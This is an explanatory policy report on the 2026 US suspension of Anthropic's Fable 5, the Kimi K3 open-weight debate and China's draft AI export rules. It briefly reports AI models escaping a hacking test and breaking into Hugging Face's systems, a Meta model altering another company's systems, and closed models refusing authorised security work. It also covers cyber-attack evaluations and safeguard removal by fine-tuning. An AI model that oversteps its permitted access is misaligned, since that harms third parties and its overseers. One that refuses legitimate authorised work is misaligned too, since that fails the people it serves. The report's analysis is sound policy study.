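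Rozenshtein considers a different theory, in which the models' answers are the exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software might therefore need a licence. Under this theory, the government could control particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

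Weights are a clearer case because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent Fable 5's weights to a company in Toronto, the recipient could run the model without Anthropic, and a complete copy would have left the country. Handing the weights to a foreign colleague in California would probably be a deemed export too, though a court that classed weights as object code might disagree. (A developer who posted them for the whole world could try to rely on the published exclusion.)

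A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, since the weights never leave the servers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including, as Rozenshtein points out, some researchers who might be needed to fix the safeguards.

In January 2026 the US House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill's passage suggests that many representatives thought existing law did not cover such use, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

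The government's other powers were no better suited. The January 2025 control on closed weights placed no limits on remote use, and the government had promised not to enforce it. The Treasury Department has used the emergency powers act to ban some cloud services to Russia, but the Berman Amendment limits that act, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

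Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). It is an American company based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to them directly. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to ask for a halt to its enforcement in the meantime.

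Legion claimed that the department had exceeded its powers under both the 2018 act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and called Fable 5 integral to its platform, although the model had been on sale for three days.

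Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* on 7 July. The case therefore left open whether answering a prompt is an export. Anthropic, which had more at stake than any customer, negotiated instead of joining the suit. The department could still send a similar letter to another developer, which would have no judgment to cite.

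### Naming two models instead of defining a class

Lutnick's letter applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", not to a class of dangerous models defined by compute, abilities or test scores. Anthropic knew at once which products it had to withdraw, and every other developer knew that the order did not apply to it. Officials did not have to choose a test harness or decide how to score a model that cheats. They acted within days of the release, while an ordinary regulation would have taken months or years.

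Naming models in an order leaves its scope unclear, because developers keep updating them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now advertises a further version. Lutnick's main sentence referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", probably as shorthand for the two version 5 models. A narrow reading would have let Anthropic avoid the June order by retraining a model slightly and giving it a new number, while a broad reading would have covered later versions that nobody had found dangerous.

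The order also left out models with similar abilities. EFF objected that other language models could help with cyberattacks about as well and faced nothing stricter than a voluntary scheme, in which companies submit models for security tests 30 days before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The order against Anthropic, by contrast, was legally binding and backed by penalties.

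Fair notice means that people can find out what a rule requires before the government punishes them for breaking it. Anthropic had notice in a narrow sense, because the letter threatened penalties only for what the company did afterwards. But before 12 June Anthropic could not have known what would lead to such a letter, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Other developers learned very little from the letter about how to avoid receiving one. The encryption rules that the Ninth Circuit panel rejected in *Bernstein* had a similar defect, since officials could refuse a licence without any specific standard.

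The most obvious general rule would have barred any model whose safeguards somebody can bypass. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this standard would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness. Anthropic later proposed a scale that rates the severity of a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. The first measure is much the same as marginal risk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, so a government that adopted it would rely on a standard written by the companies it regulates.

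Singling out one company also invites suspicion about officials' motives. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, so this doesn't prove that the order was a punishment. If officials had applied a stated standard to every developer, outsiders could have checked whether they treated Anthropic differently.

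A government can name a single model and still apply a general standard. The European Commission may designate a single model as a systemic risk, but it must use criteria listed in the AI Act. Amodei had asked for something similar in an essay shortly before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, put forward a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, and his office cited the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI among the reasons for it.

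### What people used while Fable 5 was gone

The suspension is a rare case of the public losing its best model overnight. Many people regarded Fable 5 as the most advanced model in the world, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). Anthropic's customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or buy GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cybersecurity, and that the founder of the South Korean developer Upstage called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible.

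Developers outside the United States also looked at open-weight models, which a US order could not switch off. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, released GLM-5.2 during the suspension, and the newsletter *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* ranked it first among open models. Cohere and Moonshot released open-weight coding models at about the same time. Two of the three releases were already under way when the order arrived, according to Feedbagel, which relays an article from The New Stack. The order may have made customers take them more seriously.

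For research tasks, a customer who lost Fable 5 could get nearly the same result by combining models that were still available. In a test from those weeks, OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, sent 100 research tasks to several models at once and merged their answers. A panel of three cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 64.7 per cent at roughly half the cost of Fable 5, which scored 65.3 per cent alone. The panel also beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 working alone. OpenRouter was promoting its own product, and performance on research tasks is weak evidence of skill at breaking into computers.

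Spending data exist only for the period after Fable 5 came back. Ramp, a company-card provider, estimates AI use from the bills of 70,000 companies. Willison (2026) reports that in July 28 per cent of these companies' spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8, and much less went to Fable 5. Tunguz, an investor, cites Ramp figures showing that a month after launch Fable 5 accounted for about 11 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models and 6 per cent of the tokens used. Willison thinks the high price put customers off, which is at least as good an explanation as lasting distrust after the suspension. Companies evidently did most of their work with cheaper models even when they could choose the best one.

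These figures don't measure the effect of the suspension itself, because they don't show how many users switched in June or how many came back. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. The effect on security is even less clear. The executives who signed the open letter said that defenders had lost their best tools, while officials wanted to keep those tools from hostile armies and spies. Neither side has published a count of attacks prevented or of flaws that went unrepaired. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, certainly lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

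The suspension is also an imperfect guide to the effects of a ban on publishing weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because customers had no copies of the weights, and it could bring the model back with a better classifier. Had it published the weights on 9 June, people with copies could have kept running them after the 12th, regardless of what Lutnick wrote. They would also have had something close to Mythos 5, because the classifiers do not come with the weights and fine-tuning can remove the model's own refusals. A ban on publishing weights has to apply before the release, when nobody has built anything on the model yet, so it would not cause a sudden outage like the one in June. It would instead prevent work that people could have done with the weights, and that loss is much harder to count.

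## Kimi K3 and the American dispute over open weights in 2026

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. According to The Decoder, K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. Once people had downloaded K3, the Commerce Department could not take it away from the public as it had Fable 5. Officials, AI companies and researchers argued for the rest of the summer about whether the United States should restrict open-weight models.

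### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. A personal computer can't run a model this large. But anyone with a modern rack of AI chips can run it and charge others to use it, with few restrictions, as Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3* points out. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to host the model for customers Moonshot had turned away.

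Moonshot's comparisons of K3 with rival models mixed results from different test setups. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the company ran K3 with its own harness but used each rival's best score with any harness. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate K3's reliability.

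Government testers found a much wider gap in hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July, before the weights came out. They used ExploitBench, which tests attack-writing on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at such work, scored 24 per cent. Leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the test's most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

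The testers also tested K3 on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. CAISI concluded that K3 can attack a small, badly defended network by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access. The simulation was easier than a real network because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

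These results were preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot was hosting K3, the testers could run only a few of their usual tests, and they based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do at full ability. With safeguards on, those models often refuse when a member of the public asks for an attack, whereas K3 attempted every attack in the tests despite its safeguards. K3, which scored 32 per cent, may therefore be more useful to an attacker without special access than a closed model that scored 76 per cent.

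The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other work. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer who trained on their answers would collect few good examples. Because of this gap in performance, a threshold based on general rankings would have put K3 at or near the frontier, while one based on the ability to run code on a well-built target would have allowed its release.

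### How many months open models lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, is a broader measurement of the lag between open and closed models. AISI measures the lag as the number of months between the release of an open model and that of the closed model that performed about as well. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need an expert. It also ran the models on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones".

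| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The summary leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the simulated network, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier for hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track during a long task. AISI thinks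 it may have underrated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness.

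AISI's figures cover only hacking. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 cited outside data that put the gap at four to eight months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about four months.

A lag calculated this way shows only how long open models took to catch up in the past. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched closed models from November and February. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. If an open model matched those two in October, the lag would be six months. If none had done so by the following April, the lag would be at least a year, and the July measurement would still have been correct.

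### The restrictions officials considered

By about 20 July, news outlets were reporting that parts of the Trump administration wanted to restrict Chinese models, according to PPC Land. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the options. The Commerce Department had considered supply-chain restrictions and adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office had considered officially warning against using Chinese models. A year earlier, the administration had considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

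These measures would have restricted what Americans did with K3 after its release, but none would have stopped Moonshot from publishing it. A constitutional challenge would therefore probably have depended on users' right to receive information rather than a Chinese company's right to publish. The Entity List would also have been awkward to use, because it normally controls what people send to a foreign company, not what they download from it.

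Officials were angry about distillation as well as worried about security. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. If he meant Fable 5, Moonshot had little time, because the public could use that model for only three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3's launch. A developer can distil another model late in training, so the dates don't disprove the accusation, but they suggest that K3 acquired much of its ability in other ways.

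### The industry letter

On 24 July, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and dozens of other signatories urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. PPC Land initially counted 77 organisations. The list in Microsoft's published copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), later grew to about 270 and includes Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI income from closed models, joined that weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

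The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They expect competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers to lower costs, and they value customers' freedom to keep their data and change suppliers. Many signatories would also profit. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, and one of its executives, Dean Ball, argued on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

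On security, the signatories admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban because they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure, whose faults outsiders could not see.

An attack that same month gave some support to the point about defenders. OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Manhattan Institute, safeguards on leading closed models blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff for help analysing the attack, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, so the attacking models could do things that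 the defenders' models refused to do. The law firm itself uses open models for security work that commercial services refuse even when the client has authorised it in writing.

This is good evidence that defenders need models that won't refuse their requests, but weaker evidence that developers must publish the most capable weights, because Hugging Face managed with a model some months behind the frontier. Mishcon de Reya thinks giving vetted professionals greater access, with real accountability, would probably be better than either unrestricted downloads or closed services that can withdraw abilities without notice.

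The letter does not mention China or K3, though Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3's debut prompted it. The letter also does not propose a level of danger at which a developer should keep weights private. The signatories object to "premature restrictions", which leaves room for later ones.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would address neither of his main fears.

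Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to win lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. The worst model might be one that a developer trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security services. His second fear is that criminals or terrorists will use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, because nobody can monitor or recall them, but the attackers are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

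He proposed three measures instead. The first was for the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. The second was for it to act against industrial-scale distillation. The third was to require all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with exemptions for weaker models from startups and universities. He added that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

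Amodei did not say how capable a "sufficiently capable" model is, or what should happen to a model that fails. In his earlier essay, he wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. If the same power applied here, his proposal would forbid publishing some models, based on a capability threshold, rather than ban open weights as a category, but the effect on a developer whose model was above the threshold would be much the same. He also left open whether better training methods could make an open release safe, and cited research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts.

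Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter but rejected its most important claim about security. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving both sides the same model would then help the attacker more. Software defenders can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, so Amodei could be right about biology and the signatories about software. A rule that named specific capabilities would allow for this difference, unlike a general policy on open weights.

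Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet. Mishcon de Reya takes the suspicion seriously but thinks Anthropic's exemption for smaller developers is the right structure, as long as AI companies do not set the thresholds alone.

### Whether acting against distillation amounts to a ban

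Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, had accused Anthropic of seeking a ban before Amodei posted his denial. In *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), published on 12 July, he wrote that Anthropic was "effectively asking for" the removal of nearly all Chinese open-weight models from the United States. Part of his reasoning is that American companies that host, adapt or build on open models need those models to keep improving. If the government barred the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation, these companies would lose their main source of better models, and Anthropic would lose its cheapest competitors.

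Lambert's conclusion depends on how the government acts against distillation. If it helped companies identify and close fraudulent accounts, Chinese models might improve more slowly, but Americans could still download them. If it put Moonshot on the Entity List or told American companies not to host K3, the effect would be close to the ban he feared. In his post, Amodei rejects a blanket ban as a remedy but asks for "policy interventions" without naming any. Axios reported that officials angry about distillation could choose the harsher measures. Lambert therefore had reason to worry about what Anthropic's campaign might lead to, even if Amodei meant what he wrote.

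Lambert would leave enforcement to the companies. He argues that if Anthropic's models are as dangerous as it claims, it should either be able to secure the API through which rivals copy them or not offer them that way. He points out that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos while it was still in a limited trial. His criticism of Anthropic's security is fair, but his argument is less persuasive as policy. Distillers can spread their questions over many accounts that look like ordinary customers, and security strict enough to stop all of them might make the API useless to legitimate users.

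He also expected government officials to ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly above the level of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and he thought an open model would cross that line within six months. He expected the line to move up over time, but much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, because closed models are easier to secure and their makers have better lobbyists.

### The case for reviewing open and closed models alike

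Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the industry letter achieved too much. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from a safety review. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during testing through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for this business decision to exempt the model from the tests its predecessor needed.

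Critics of such reviews say that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them. That reply is weak because a company can detect and stop some of those attempts on its own servers. A better answer is that reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, so that they test what an attacker would have.

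MacCarthy accepts that a review has little force unless the government can ban the models that fail. Lambert had argued that an American ban would achieve nothing if China did not adopt one too, because anyone who wanted the model could still get it. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He adds that governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material without expecting every criminal to obey.

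MacCarthy's answer works better for K3 than for a small model. Most people who want to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters must rent the hardware, and a ban would make that difficult in the United States. It would do little to stop a foreign army or a rich criminal group that could rent hardware elsewhere. MacCarthy concedes that stopping them requires international cooperation, particularly with China. Amodei and Lambert reach the same conclusion from opposing positions. MacCarthy differs from Lambert mainly in wanting the United States to act first. He would require any model sold in the American market to pass a review, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate.

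### The August framework

The administration exempted open models from its framework for testing AI models before release. President Trump had signed an executive order in June calling for a voluntary testing system, and officials described the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, so the public knows its contents only through people who attended the briefings.

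According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a "covered frontier model" as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Developers submit such models for a government review of up to 30 days before release. During that time they store the model in a highly secure environment, limit their employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Under its own terms, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once their developers have released them.

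"State of the art" is a relative threshold, and an unusually hard one to apply. Officials would look at performance on hacking benchmarks, but the White House and a developer could read the phrase differently, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Wall Street Journal, 2026). Ramkumar reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reports in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the threshold is classified and that officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate".

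Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to defend. A developer near the threshold can't tell whether the framework applies to its next model, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies equally. The framework is voluntary, which might make this matter less, but industry executives who had just watched the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky.

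The exemption for open models also creates an odd incentive. A company with a state-of-the-art closed model faces a month of government testing, but apparently faces none if it announces that it will publish the weights. Few companies would give away a valuable model to avoid the delay, but the rule still checks closed releases more closely than open ones, even though closed releases are easier to reverse. Fortune reports that smaller and open-source developers also object, because they fear customers will come to prefer closed models with a government stamp of approval.

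Critics also questioned what the exemption would do for China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models are largely the same as the best Chinese ones, and that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, replied in effect that critics were asking too much of the framework. He argued that a voluntary scheme was never going to cover K3, because Moonshot has no reason to seek Washington's approval. That defence does not apply to American open models such as Meta's, whose developers could easily take part. Officials may have recognised this. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, they told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

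### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress also avoided restricting publication. Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, but Americans could still use K3. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in early September that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the bill. It would require the Commerce Department to compare the adoption, cost, capabilities and performance of "foreign adversary" models with those of qualified American ones and publish the results, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. *GT Voice*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this a double standard because the bill promotes one country's open models and warns against another's.

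The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, comes closer to the review that MacCarthy wants. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the bill's duties depend on what a system can do. Companies that train frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California and New York with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes.

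### What people conclude from a lag of a few months

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that open models are several months behind the best closed ones, but they disagree about what follows. AISI treats the lag as four to seven months in which defenders who can use the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses, before attackers can download something similar without safeguards. The lag only helps organisations that have this access and can act quickly. Mishcon de Reya agrees that closed weights "may buy time" but thinks they won't change the long-term outcome. It advises organisations to assume that attackers will have the same tools, as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the algorithm.

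Amodei believes that distillation has kept the gap short by letting Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He would lengthen it by limiting both chips and distillation. Lambert thinks open models will soon match Mythos whatever Washington does. He wants an American company to publish a comparable model quickly, so that Congress stops seeing open weights as a Chinese threat. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the same four-to-seven-month gap from AISI as a reason for the United States to make safer open models a national priority.

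These views rest on different guesses about what American policy can change. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so forbidding American companies to publish weights would hardly affect how soon people can download a model with a dangerous ability. Forbidding Americans to use Chinese weights wouldn't affect that either. Chip controls and action against distillation might delay it, though nobody has measured by how many months. An American open model could win users away from K3, but it would do little to prevent misuse, since attackers could keep using the Chinese models.

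The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has the most detailed plan for competing with Chinese models. By its figures, they made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. It blames this partly on the irregular timing of American open releases, which developers cannot plan around. The large AI companies are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the institute's plan, a company that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

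The institute admits that these models would have to meet tight requirements. They must be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, without exposing the companies' trade secrets. The lag makes these requirements harder to meet. If Chinese open models match the closed frontier after four to eight months, an American model published a year after launch would already be out of date. To compete, the company would have to publish models only a few months old, while it was still selling them and defenders were still repairing the flaws found with them. The promised date and the promised evaluation could also conflict, because a model that fails the evaluation will miss the date.

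A proposal from Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, avoids that conflict by setting no dates. As SmarterX describes it, a model's developer starts with monitored access through an API and widens it in stages, up to a full release of the weights, only when the evidence supports each step. Outside developers would have less certainty about when they could build on a model, which was the institute's main complaint about American releases. Both proposals compete with a steady supply of free Chinese models, though Beijing's draft export rules of October 2026 cast doubt on whether that supply will continue.

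## China's draft export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, and they include the weights of very large or highly ranked models. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment, according to a copy of the announcement on the Chinese technology site IT Home.

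The catalogue dates from 2001 and has two lists. Companies cannot export technologies on the "prohibited" list and need a licence to export those on the "restricted" list (Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*). The draft puts six AI technologies on the prohibited list and 17 on the restricted list. Getting a licence can take two steps. When Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, while President Trump was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, exporters needed official consent before they could negotiate and a final permit before they transferred anything (Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020)). A Chinese trade expert said at the time that the rules also covered transfers within a single company.

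Officials had been preparing the AI entries for months. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a July press report that the Commerce Ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The published draft is much closer to the registration option.

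### Which models need a licence

The main entry covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft, reports three tests:

- the developer trained the model with at least 10^26 FLOP;
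- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model's capability is at a "global leading level", which a note defines as the world's top ten.

A separate entry restricts models that are trained on China's "important data" and then provide a service. The cyberspace regulator defines such data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be on the prohibited list.

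A model is covered if it meets any one of the four tests. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the three technical tests as alternatives, with the data test beside them, and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal also calls compute, size and ranking alternative conditions. News reports disagreed. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press story, joined size and world-leading ability with "or". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described models trained on important data "and" containing at least two trillion parameters, or ranking in the top ten. Under that wording, a model with three trillion parameters and no important data in its training could have been exported freely unless it ranked in the top ten.

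The data test does not apply if the important data were lawfully available to the public. It also does not apply if four conditions are all met: the important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, they did not substantially improve core research ability in the field, they cannot reappear in the model's answers, and the developer took the necessary security measures. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these exceptions do not exempt a model that meets one of the technical tests.

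### Kimi K3, Qwen and DeepSeek under the tests

The compute test would not currently cover any Chinese model. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP, and that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25. The drafters may have borrowed the threshold from the United States, where AI companies have more chips than Chinese companies do. China's Commerce Ministry said it had referred to international practice, and in May 2025 one of the ministry's websites carried a Chinese translation of the American AI Diffusion Rule, whose translators hoped it would help Chinese departments.

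ChinaTalk names four Chinese models above the two-trillion-parameter threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.AI had none, but each had a model near or above one trillion parameters, and their next releases could exceed the threshold.

The table applies the tests to three models as if their developers still kept the weights private.

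| Test | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No |
| Two trillion parameters | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes | No |
| World's top ten | Probably, on general benchmarks | Depends on the ranking | Yes, by use in October |
| Important data | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Licence needed? | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it stays in a top ten |

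The draft excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not cover the weights of K3, which Moonshot published in July. ChinaTalk notes that this exclusion gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule is final.

### What a parameter count measures

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its experts (blocks of weights) for each token. This amounts to 104 billion parameters, about 4 per cent of the total. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, while the number used per token determines how much arithmetic it does. A conventional model with 400 billion parameters would use all of them for each token. It would therefore do almost four times as much arithmetic per token as K3, but have only a fifth of the parameters needed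 to meet the test.

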